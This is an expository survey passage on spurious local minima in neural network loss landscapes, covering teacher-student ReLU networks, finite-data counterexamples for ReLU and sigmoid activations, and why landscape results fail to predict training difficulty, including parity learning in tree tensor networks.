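Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the positive results for problems such as matrix completion and dictionary learning do not extend to this one. They had no formula for the critical points of F, so they searched for candidates with gradient descent and then proved that a spurious minimum lies close by. The argument has five steps.

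1. Run gradient descent from a random start until the gradient is almost zero. Keep the endpoint w if its loss is clearly above zero.
2. Show that the gradient at w has length at most ε, that every Hessian eigenvalue there is at least some λ > 0, and that the third derivatives near w are at most B in size.
3. At distance t from w, the loss then exceeds F(w) by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. If ε is small enough, this is positive everywhere on some small sphere around w.
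4. The loss has a lowest point in the ball inside this sphere. That point cannot lie on the sphere, where the loss is higher than at w, so it is a local minimum.
5. Bound how much the loss can change within the ball. If it cannot fall to zero, the minimum is spurious.

The radius of the ball is only about 2ε/λ. Rounding errors could invalidate such a proof, so Safran and Shamir checked the bounds with symbolic arithmetic. For the smallest eigenvalue, they computed an approximate decomposition of the Hessian and rigorously bounded its error.

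They found spurious minima for every n = k from 6 to 20 and, with one extra student neuron, for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19. The same minima exist when the input has more dimensions. Spurious minima also exist for almost all randomly chosen teachers of these sizes in high dimensions, because random vectors there are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and a small change to the loss does not eliminate a strict minimum. For k below 6, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

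### One neuron pointing the wrong way

The smallest example has six neurons in each network. The table shows the student's weights at the spurious minimum, with one column for each teacher direction.

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| w₂ | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| w₃ | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
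| w₄ | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| w₅ | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
| w₆ | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 |

Five neurons nearly match v₂ through v₆. The remaining neuron, w₁, should match v₁ but points about 140 degrees away from it. Such a neuron is called anti-aligned.

The identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 helps to explain why this arrangement is stable. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, use it to split the loss into an absolute-value part and a linear part:

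F = ⅛ E[(Σᵢ |wᵢ·x| − Σⱼ |vⱼ·x|)²] + ⅛‖Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ‖².

The absolute-value part of the loss is the same for v₁ and −v₁. If w₁ = −v₁ and the other neurons are correct, this part is zero and the linear part is ⅛‖2v₁‖² = ½. The other neurons can reduce the linear part by tilting toward v₁. In the example, their components along v₁ add up to 1.54 and w₁ contributes −0.60, so the total is 0.94, close to the correct value of 1. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.025. Once the other neurons have compensated, turning w₁ slightly back toward v₁ raises the loss.

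The student's predictions at this point are still good. The variance of the target is about 0.34k, or 2.0 for six neurons, and the mean squared error is 2F, or about 0.05, which is only about 2.5% of the variance. The curvature is also weak, with a smallest Hessian eigenvalue of 0.0047, compared with about 0.09 at a global minimum.

### How often gradient descent gets stuck

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of sizes. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, by Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, repeated the experiment with 10,000 starting points, using equations that track the inner products between the weight vectors. The table shows the share of runs that ended in spurious minima.

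| k | n = k, Safran and Shamir | n = k, Huang and colleagues | n = k + 1, Safran and Shamir | n = k + 1, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0% | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 13 | 73.0% | 63.9% | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
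| 20 | 94.0% | 94.8% | – | – |

When the student and teacher networks have the same width, the spurious minima are a serious obstacle to finding the teacher's weights, and the problem gets worse as the networks grow. The landscape is therefore not benign, and gradient descent's success on small networks does not carry over to larger ones.

For k between 10 and 20, the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir's runs reached have an average loss of 0.02 to 0.03, so the student leaves about 1% of the target's variance unexplained. The best linear predictor with a constant term would leave 27% unexplained. If a 1% error is acceptable, these runs support Ma's hypothesis that local minima are approximately global, even though most runs at the larger sizes fail to reach a global minimum.

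One extra neuron makes failure much rarer, and Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima for n up to 20 with two or more extra neurons. But the benefit of a single extra neuron fades as k grows. With one extra neuron, the failure rate at k = 15 is about the same as at k = 8 without it, and the rate at k = 19 is close to the 45.5% that Safran and Shamir found at k = 11 without it. Two extra neurons may likewise only delay the problem, and the results up to n = 20 do not show that two are enough for much larger networks.

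### Splitting a neuron

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved part of why extra neurons help. If one neuron w at a spurious minimum is split into two, αw and (1 − α)w with 0 < α < 1, the student computes the same function as before, and the new point is still critical. But the two neurons can now move in opposite directions, to αw + δu and (1 − α)w − δu.

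For a single neuron, the Hessian block is ½I + H′, where ½I comes from the neuron's own squared output and H′ comes from its interaction with the other neurons and the targets. If the neuron is split in two and the parts move in opposite directions, u and −u, the ½I contributions cancel and the remaining curvature is proportional to uᵀH′u. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downward when u is the corresponding eigenvector, so splitting the neuron turns the minimum into a strict saddle.

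Safran and colleagues proved that at least one neuron has this property at every spurious minimum with n ≤ k where the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98. They could not prove that the length condition always holds, so they tested it for every n = k from 6 to 100, with 500 standard random starts per size and 100 starts with very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition. At each one, H′ had a negative eigenvalue for every neuron, so it doesn't matter which neuron one splits.

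The theorem covers only copies of minima from the narrower network, and a wider network can also have new minima. In Safran and Shamir's example with k = 8 and n = 9, seven neurons nearly match seven of the targets. The other two point away from the eighth target, but in different directions, so this minimum does not come from splitting one neuron into two parallel parts.

Extra neurons also make the landscape less convex around the global minima. With n = k there are k! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons, and the loss is strongly convex near each. With n > k, two student neurons can add up to one target neuron in any proportion, so the global minima form continuous sets. Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is then not convex in any neighborhood of a global minimum where it is differentiable. For example, if two student neurons both equal ½v₁ and move to ½v₁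 + δu and ½v₁ − δu, with u perpendicular to v₁, the output changes only for inputs that activate exactly one of them. The loss therefore rises in proportion to δ³, much more slowly than the usual δ². So the benefit of extra width cannot come from improving the landscape everywhere.

### Families of minima

Because the teacher's neurons are interchangeable, many of the minima follow a regular pattern across network sizes. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, used these symmetries to follow families of minima as k grows. The pattern in the six-neuron example gives a spurious minimum for every k ≥ 6. With one extra neuron, the corresponding minima exist for k ≥ 8, and with two they become saddles. For another family, in which every neuron is anti-aligned, one extra neuron is enough to turn the minima into saddles. Arjevani and Field note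 that less symmetric families may need more than two.

Their calculation may also explain why training rarely finds minima that still exist. For large k, adding one neuron lowers the smallest Hessian eigenvalue in the six-neuron pattern's family from about 0.09 to about 0.004, so the minimum is close to becoming a saddle. According to Arjevani and Field, as the minimum approaches this change, many existing saddles move toward it and the region from which gradient descent reaches it shrinks rapidly.

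Huang and colleagues sort the minima by the number of anti-aligned neurons. They assume that neurons within each group, aligned or anti-aligned, behave alike. For n = k, this assumption reduces the conditions for a critical point to 11 equations, which they solve numerically. The predicted losses closely match those at which their simulated runs stop. For k = 17, the runs ended as follows.

| Anti-aligned neurons | n = 17 | n = 18 | n = 19 |
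|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With 18 neurons, about 19% of the runs fall outside these rows. Some of these runs had not converged, and Huang and colleagues also show minima with five and six anti-aligned neurons at this size.

The extra neuron removes minima with few errors more effectively than those with many. At n = 18, Huang and colleagues found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned neuron, but solutions with two or more persist. These are new arrangements, not narrower solutions with an inactive neuron added. With 19 neurons, 0.36% of the runs still ended in spurious minima, which Safran and Shamir could have missed because they did only 1,000 runs per size. The rate is uncertain because Huang and colleagues report two different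 shares of gradient descent runs that reached the global minimum at this size, 99.63% in one comparison and 77.50% in another.

The absence of this family seems to contradict Arjevani and Field's proof that minima with the six-neuron pattern still exist with one extra neuron. The difference may come from how the minima were counted. In Safran and Shamir's nine-neuron example, two student neurons share the one target that the student gets wrong, so a search for a single anti-aligned neuron would miss this minimum. In any case, a numerical search that finds no such minimum does not refute a proof that one exists.

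Results with other activation functions support the explanation based on absolute values. Huang and colleagues also found anti-aligned neurons with the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but not with the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. The error function satisfies g(−z) = −g(z), so it has no part that stays the same when a neuron reverses direction.

They also tried to prevent this compensation by requiring the student's weight vectors to stay orthonormal. The aligned neurons then cannot all tilt toward the missing target, so these families of spurious minima cannot exist. Yet eliminating them was not enough to make training succeed. At n = k = 17, no run reached the global minimum within the time allowed, and most stopped at losses around 0.2, several times higher than those of the usual spurious minima.

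### Minima that training never finds

*Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023) compares minima that gradient methods reach with hidden minima, which these methods never reach from standard random starts. The hidden minima include the family in which every neuron is anti-aligned. As k grows, their loss approaches ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, while the loss of the six-neuron pattern falls toward zero, roughly as 0.3/k.

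The loss at a typical random start grows in proportion to k and is far above the loss at both kinds of minima, so a low starting loss does not explain why gradient descent avoids the hidden ones. The curvature gives no obvious explanation either, since the Hessian eigenvalues at the two kinds differ only by terms of order 1/√k. Arjevani shows that these small terms change the paths along which the loss rises most slowly away from a minimum. The paths leaving hidden minima have different symmetries from those leaving the others. This geometric difference does not yet explain why training reaches only one kind.

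As in the matrix sensing instance with a built-in spurious minimum, we can infer little about whether training will end at a bad minimum from a proof that one exists.

### Adding a linear skip connection

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the student's output, where b is trained along with the other weights. This term can correct any error in the linear part of the loss, so only the absolute-value part remains. An anti-aligned neuron is then harmless, and the other neurons no longer need to tilt. If w₁ = −v₁, setting b = v₁ makes the fit exact, because ReLU(−z) + z = ReLU(z).

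Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this removes the spurious minima when all the teacher's weight vectors lie in one plane. They also train the output weights, which are all fixed at 1 in the experiments above. If the teacher's output weights are positive, and the student has a skip connection and at least as many neurons as the teacher, then every local minimum with nonnegative student output weights fits the target exactly. The theorem does not show that the saddles are strict or that gradient descent converges quickly, so it establishes only a partially benign landscape for these output weights.

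The proof uses the fact that |w·x| is the same for w and −w, so each neuron can be represented by the line through its weight vector. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines would have to alternate with the teacher's around a circle. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If they have the same number, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss curves downward.

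Without the skip connection, extra width may not help at all. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a student of any width from three upward has a spurious minimum when the teacher has three neurons of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. At the three-neuron student's spurious minimum, one neuron lacks the downward curvature that makes splitting useful in the orthonormal case. Splitting that neuron into any number of parallel neurons still gives a local minimum. The benefit of extra neurons in Safran and Shamir's experiments therefore depends on the teacher.

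Six orthonormal vectors do not lie in a plane, so the skip theorem does not cover Safran and Shamir's example. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, and they do not know how to extend it to higher dimensions.

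## Nonlinear networks fitted to finite data sets

The teacher-student results assume unlimited Gaussian data, but real training uses a finite data set with real-world targets. Spurious minima also exist in this setting, and ReLU networks have them for almost every data set. These minima are typically flat, so they do not contradict theorems that rule out bad basins in wide networks.

### A spurious minimum for almost every data set

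Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, study networks with one hidden layer, trained to minimize half the sum of squared errors. They proved that the loss has a spurious local minimum under four conditions:

- The network has one output, and no linear function (with a constant term) fits the data exactly.
- All the inputs are distinct.
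- The activation function is ReLU-like, with a positive slope for positive inputs and a different, nonnegative slope for negative inputs.
- The hidden layer has at least two neurons.

Nearly all real regression problems with one output meet the first two conditions. The inputs must be distinct because two identical inputs with conflicting targets could make the linear fit the best possible one. The two slopes can be as close as 1.001 and 1, so the guarantee that deep linear networks have no spurious minima fails once the activation is even slightly nonlinear.

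The construction uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active. With large enough biases, every hidden neuron is active on every training input, so the network computes a linear function on the data. The remaining weights can be chosen to make this function the least-squares fit. A small enough change to the weights keeps every neuron active, so the loss cannot fall below that of the best linear fit, and the point is a local minimum. There are infinitely many such minima, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged.

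Yun and colleagues show that the minimum is spurious by constructing weights with a lower loss. They sort the data by the linear prediction and look for a cut where the errors below it don't add up to zero. Two neurons facing in opposite directions can then shift all predictions below the cut slightly one way and all those above it the other way. For example, the best line through the targets 0, 0, 1 at the inputs 0, 1, 2 predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, with a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Raising the lowest prediction by 1/9 and lowering the other two by 1/9 reduces the loss to about 0.065. If no suitable cut exists, the proof needs a more delicate argument.

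### Three data points

The smallest interesting case has the inputs −1, 0, 1 and the targets 1, 0, 1. The best linear fit is the constant 2/3, and its loss is

½(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3.

Two ReLU neurons can fit the data exactly, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

Write the network as

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c.

The construction gives w₁ = w₂ = 0, b₁ = 5/3, b₂ = 1, v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and c = −1, so the output is 2/3 everywhere. Near this point, f(x) = sx + t on the three inputs, where s = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ and t = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + c. The loss is then

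1/3 + s² + (3/2)(t − 2/3)²,

which is never below 1/3. The seven parameters affect the loss only through s and t, so the minimum is a flat set with five dimensions.

The same network has other spurious minima, depending on which inputs activate the neurons.

| Where the two neurons are active | Predictions at −1, 0, 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| both at every input | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| both at no input | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3 |
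| both only at 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 |
| one only at −1, the other only at 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the network has the same output at −1 and 0 because no neuron is active at either input, and this remains true under small changes to the weights. Adding neurons does not help if they are all active only at 1, so the first three rows describe spurious minima at every width.

Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, had already built small data sets with minima like these. In one of them, a network with three ReLU neurons divides the inputs into two regions and uses two neurons for the simpler region and one for the more complex region. The better solution reverses this allocation, but moving a neuron from one region to the other would first raise the loss. They also proved the general version of the second row. If every neuron in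 some layer is inactive on all the data, the network can only predict a constant, and no gradient reaches the weights that would reactivate those neurons.

### Smooth activations and a theorem from 1995

All these minima depend on the straight pieces of the ReLU, so one might expect smooth activations to remove them. In 1995, Yu and Chen published a theorem that seemed to confirm this for wide networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It stated that every local minimum is global if the network has one hidden layer with at least as many neurons as data points, and some input coordinate takes a different value at every data point.

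The claim is plausible. Suppose there are N data points, and collect the hidden neurons' outputs in a matrix with one column per data point. If this matrix has rank N, then for any targets, some choice of output weights fits them exactly. The loss is convex in the output weights, so moving them straight toward that choice lowers the loss. If the rank is below N, a tiny change to the hidden weights usually raises it to N.

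Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that the theorem is nevertheless false. Their idea works on the same three data points. The sigmoid curves downward for positive inputs, whereas the ReLU never curves downward. Every hidden neuron has an input weight of 0 and a bias of 1, and positive output weights make the network's output 2/3. After any small change to the weights and biases, each neuron's input is still positive between −1 and 1, and each output weight is still positive. The network's output is therefore concave on that interval, so its value at 0 is at least the average of its values at −1 and 1. The targets 1, 0, 1 violate this constraint, and the best fit that satisfies it is the constant 2/3. The point is therefore a local minimum with a loss of 1/3, however many neurons there are, although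 three sigmoid neurons can fit any three targets exactly.

The argument fails because the small change that raises the rank can also raise the loss slightly. A downhill path starts from the new point, but it falls below the original loss only after leaving the neighborhood of the original point.

### How far the counterexample reaches

Ding and colleagues extended the construction to networks of any depth and width with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer. The activation function only has to be twice differentiable around some point where its value, slope and curvature are all nonzero. Sigmoid, softplus and most other smooth activations meet this condition, and every continuous function is arbitrarily close to one that does.

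The theorem also restricts the data. With d input coordinates, the number of data points N must satisfy

d²/2 + 3d/2 < N.

This leaves enough freedom to choose errors that are uncorrelated with a constant, with each input coordinate and with each product of two different coordinates. The errors must still correlate with the squared coordinates, with a sign that makes any bending of the network's output increase the loss. With one input coordinate, three data points are enough. Ding and colleagues do not consider the restriction strong, because practical data sets can have more than d² examples. But MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the formula requires more than 308,504 images, and the training set has only 60,000.

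The restriction on the targets matters more. For given inputs, the theorem shows only that some targets produce a spurious minimum, and the targets constructed in its proof form a set of volume zero. In the example, changing the targets to 1, 0, 1.1 tilts the best linear fit, so the constant solution is no longer a critical point of the loss.

Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for the special case of networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, with more than five data points and at least as many neurons as data points. For almost all inputs, spurious minima then exist for a set of targets with positive volume. The proof starts from a strict minimum of a single-neuron network, which persists under small changes to the data, and splits that neuron into many. The result is still a minimum, whereas splitting turned the teacher-student minima into saddles.

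The journal version, *Suboptimal Local Minima Exist for Wide Neural Networks with Smooth Activations* (2022), concludes from these and other results that such minima are common in wide networks. The evidence supports this for ReLU-like activations. For smooth activations, the theorems show that no proof can exclude spurious minima for all targets, but not how common they are for typical data sets.

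### Why one or two data points mislead

Three is the smallest number of data points for which the construction works. If the inputs are two distinct numbers, errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with the input must both be zero, so the fit is already exact.

With one data point and one hidden neuron, the loss is (y − vσ(wx))². Ding and colleagues proved that it has no spurious minima for almost all continuous activations σ. One exception is σ(t) = t². For x = y = 1, the loss is then (1 − vw²)², which has a spurious minimum at v = −1, w = 0, where it equals 1 and rises as w moves away from 0. Adding 0.01 to the activation removes this minimum, because increasing v then lowers the loss. Ding and colleagues also proved that networks with at least two neurons have no spurious minima on two data points for a class of strictly increasing or decreasing activations that includes the sigmoid.

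These results led them to conjecture that wide networks have no spurious minima for a large set of activations. They found the counterexample only when their proof failed at three data points. For linear networks, the simplest case had been representative, since (1 − vw)² and its deep generalizations all lack spurious minima.

### What width does guarantee

The plausible argument behind the 1995 theorem still proves something weaker. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, showed that a fully connected network of any depth has no bad basins under these conditions:

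- The last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are data points.
- Some input coordinate takes a different value at every data point.
- The activation functions are continuous.
- The loss is convex in the network's output.

A basin here is a closed, bounded set of weights with strictly higher loss at every nearby point outside it. Suppose a basin contained no global minimum, so that a barrier of height h surrounded it. Starting from a point inside, a small enough change to the weights could give the matrix of hidden outputs full rank while raising the loss by less than h. From there, the loss falls steadily along some path to its lowest possible value. But that path would have to cross the barrier to leave the basin, which is a contradiction. This argument works directly for certain smooth activations, and Li and colleagues extend the conclusion to all continuous ones by approximation.

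They also showed that the width condition cannot be relaxed in general. For any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are targets and a network with N − 1 hidden neurons whose loss has a strict spurious minimum. This is a worst-case result, because they chose the targets to produce the minimum.

A strict spurious minimum is itself a bad basin, so in a sufficiently wide network every spurious minimum must be flat in some direction. The three-point ReLU example shows how one can leave such a minimum without the loss rising:

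1. Reduce v₁ from 1 to 0 while raising c from −1 to 2/3. The output stays at 2/3, so the loss stays at 1/3.
2. Now both output weights are zero, and changing the hidden weights has no effect. Turn the neurons into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).
3. Raise both output weights from 0 to 1 while lowering c from 2/3 to 0 at the same relative rate. After a fraction τ of this step, the loss is (1 − τ)²/3, so it falls steadily to zero.

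The points at the start of this path are local minima. By the end of the second step, the loss is the same but the point is no longer a local minimum. Two neurons are enough because the constant c acts like a third neuron that is always active.

Gradient descent does not follow this path. Near the spurious minimum, it corrects s and t and then stops, because the gradient is zero along the flat set. So the absence of bad basins guarantees that a path away from the minimum exists, but not that gradient descent will follow it, as in the clustering example with nonnegative factors.

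The spurious minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues found at every student width is likewise strict for three student neurons and flat for more.

### Deeper networks and other losses

Later work removed most of the conditions in Yun and colleagues' theorem. Ding and colleagues covered deep networks whose activation function is linear on some interval, provided every hidden layer is wider than the input and the network can fit the data exactly. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) dropped both requirements in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*. Their theorem requires only two neurons in each hidden layer and covers any continuous, non-polynomial activation that is linear and not constant on some interval. It holds for finite and infinite data sets and for almost any differentiable loss. Whenever the target function is not linear, the network has spurious minima with the same loss as the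 best linear fit.

The difficult part of such proofs had been finding a point with lower loss for every architecture. Christof and Kowalczyk instead used the universal approximation theorem, which states that sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. For one hidden layer, if no single neuron's output correlated with the errors of the linear fit, no sum of neurons would either, which would contradict the theorem. So some neuron's output does correlate with the errors, and adding a small multiple of it to the linear fit lowers the loss. In the three-point example, the linear fit is too low by 1/3 at the input 1, and ReLU(x) is nonzero only there, so adding a small multiple of ReLU(x) lowers the loss. These minima are therefore spurious because networks can approximate nonlinear functions.

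Christof and Kowalczyk also show that, with m parameters and d inputs, the set of minima has dimension at least m − d − 1, or at least 5 for the seven-parameter network above. For squared error on finite data, they note that the minima can be arbitrarily far from optimal and that penalizing the size of the weights does not in general remove them.

These results use activations with a linear piece, but smooth deep networks have flat spurious minima too. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed examples in fully connected sigmoid networks.

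### Small networks that get stuck

None of these theorems shows that training ends at a spurious minimum. Świrszcz and colleagues tested whether it does on a problem they call the flattened XOR, which has four points in the plane. The points (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) to the other. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer from random initial weights, using either gradient descent or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The table shows how often training succeeded.

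| Hidden neurons | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

Training small ReLU networks often fails, and adding neurons helps. In the failures that Świrszcz and colleagues examined, the network was almost linear near the data points, which resembles the minima in Yun and colleagues' theorem. Some failures may not be local minima, however, because a run can also stop on a plateau. The most informative results are for three sigmoid neurons, where gradient descent always succeeded and Adam never did, although both were minimizing the same loss.

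Constructing a spurious minimum by hand was much harder for a sigmoid network. Świrszcz and colleagues had to adjust the data points by gradient descent until a chosen set of weights became a critical point. The resulting example has ten points in two equal classes and a network with two hidden neurons. At the spurious minimum, the network classifies 40% of the points correctly, which is worse than guessing, while other weights reach 80%. They had to choose the data very precisely, which suggests that sigmoid networks of this size rarely have such minima on ordinary data.

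### Constructed minima in an image classifier

In *Truth or Backpropaganda*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) looked for spurious minima in fully connected ReLU networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They first proved that such a network, at any depth, inherits the local minima of a linear classifier whose rank is at most the width of the network's narrowest layer. Like Yun and colleagues' construction, the proof uses large biases to keep every neuron active on every training example.

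They then trained a linear classifier, which reached a loss of 1.57 and a test accuracy of about 41%. They set the weights of a deep network to copy the classifier, and compared training from those weights with training from other initializations.

| Initialization | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| default | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| copy of the linear classifier | 1.57 | 1.57 |
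| biases increased by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| biases random between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| biases random between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

In the clearest case, the copied classifier, training lowered the loss only from 1.5702 to 1.5699. Every neuron stayed active on every training image, so the network still computed a linear function on those images. The same kind of network reached a loss about 250 times lower when trained from the default initialization.

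Goldblum and colleagues describe the runs with large biases as reaching similarly bad local minima, but these endpoints cannot be exact minima if the reported loss is the usual cross-entropy. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.303, which is lower than both final losses. The network can do this by setting its last layer to zero, and the loss is convex in that layer's weights, so moving them straight toward zero lowers the loss. The runs must have stalled on a plateau. The run without momentum may not have finished training, because its final gradient was more than seven times as large as in the default run. These three runs show that a poor initialization can ruin training, but they are weak evidence about local minima.

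The minimum copied from the linear classifier is also much sharper than the one reached by default training, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 113,600 compared with 24. By the stability rule for gradient descent, staying near the copied minimum requires a step size below about 0.00002, compared with 0.08 for the other. This may be one reason ordinary training does not settle at such points. However, rescaling a ReLU network's layers changes the sharpness without changing the output, so other copies of the same minimum could be less sharp.

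Goldblum and colleagues say the theory extends to convolutional networks, and Christof and Kowalczyk say it extends to residual networks. The experiment covers only fully connected networks on a small image data set. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes a related obstacle in a toy network, where stochastic gradient descent and Adam get stuck in long, flat channels along which the weights grow without limit.

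### Minima that exist but are seldom reached

The usual reply is that spurious minima exist but training rarely finds them. Goldblum and colleagues accept a version of this, arguing that practitioners have refined initializations and training methods over many years until training avoids bad minima. They also cite a 2014 experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues found no significant local minima on the path from the starting point to the solution in realistic networks.

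The three-point example makes the reply plausible for minima where the network is linear on the data. If the input weight and bias of each ReLU neuron are independent standard Gaussians, the neuron is active at all three inputs with probability 1/4 and at none with probability 1/4. A network with n neurons therefore starts linear on the data with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for ten neurons. If all the biases start at zero, as they commonly do, every neuron is active at exactly one of the inputs −1 and 1, so the network never starts in this region. Training could still enter this region later or end at another minimum.

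The evidence for the reply is mixed. The default run on CIFAR-10 fits it, but *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* confirmed that most runs in the teacher-student problem ended at spurious minima once the networks were large enough and had equal widths. Świrszcz and colleagues suggest that learning is well behaved only when the data have a suitable structure, so the answer may depend on the data as well as on the method.

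Even where the reply is correct, it no longer relies on the argument from benign landscapes, which applies to almost any starting point. If bad minima exist, an explanation must show why a particular method avoids them from a particular starting point. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, changing only the initialization raises the loss from 0.006 to 1.57. In the flattened XOR problem, the choice between gradient descent and Adam determines whether training succeeds completely or fails completely.

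The landscape could still be benign in the region that training visits, but identifying that region requires analyzing the algorithm and its initialization, as convergence proofs for very wide networks do. Ding and colleagues conclude from their counterexamples only that the absence of spurious minima may fail to explain why extra width makes training easier. They do not claim that wide networks are hard to train.

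## Two models whose landscape does not predict how hard training is

In two simplified models, the presence or absence of spurious minima does not predict how hard training is. Tree tensor networks have no spurious minima at the points that gradient flow visits from a suitable start, yet gradient descent cannot learn some of their targets in a practical number of steps. The spiked matrix-tensor model can have exponentially many spurious minima, but in part of the parameter range where it does, gradient flow from a random start avoids them all.

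### Trees of multilinear maps

Furman and colleagues replace the chain of matrices in a deep linear network with a tree of multilinear maps, called a tree tensor network. Each node is a map that takes one or more vectors and is linear in each when the others stay fixed. The simplest example with two inputs is the product xy. Every node passes its output to its parent, and the root produces the network's output. An edge's bond dimension is the length of the vector passed along it. If the tree has no branches, the network is a deep linear network.

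Because nodes can multiply their inputs, these networks can compute logical functions. The vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0, and (0, 1) represents the bit 1. A gate with two input bits is then a 2 × 2 × 2 array whose entry at (a, b, c) is 1 if the gate outputs c on inputs a and b, and 0 otherwise.

| Input bits | Output of AND | Output of XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
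| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Connecting such arrays gives any Boolean formula that uses each input once. The parity of n bits needs n − 1 XOR gates. For n = 32, these gates take 248 numbers, while a table of the function would have over four billion rows. A gate can also ignore one or both inputs, so the same tree can compute the parity of any subset of the bits.

### Why gradient descent cannot learn parities

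Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. A statistical query returns the average of a bounded function of the input and its label, though the answer may be wrong by any amount up to a tolerance τ. Kearns proved that an algorithm that learns about the data only through such queries cannot learn the class of parities if the number of queries, the time needed to evaluate each one and 1/τ all grow at most polynomially with n.

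The proof uses the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. If we write the labels as 1 and −1, the product of two different parities averages to zero. A function with values between −1 and 1 can therefore have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ parities. For all the others, an answer that reveals nothing about the subset is within the tolerance. With n = 60 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10¹⁸ subsets, so finding the right one can take about a trillion queries.

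Gradients are such averages, so polynomially many steps of gradient descent on the whole data distribution with limited precision are not enough to learn every target of a polynomial-size tree tensor network with bond dimension 2. The same is true of ReLU networks whose width is proportional to n.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) bounds how much the gradient at fixed weights varies with the subset that defines the parity. For d input bits and any architecture, the variance over all subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² bounds the average squared length of the derivative of the network's output. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset therefore has a root-mean-square length of at most G/32,768. In the paper's experiment, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, enough to represent any parity, did no better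 than guessing at around d = 30.

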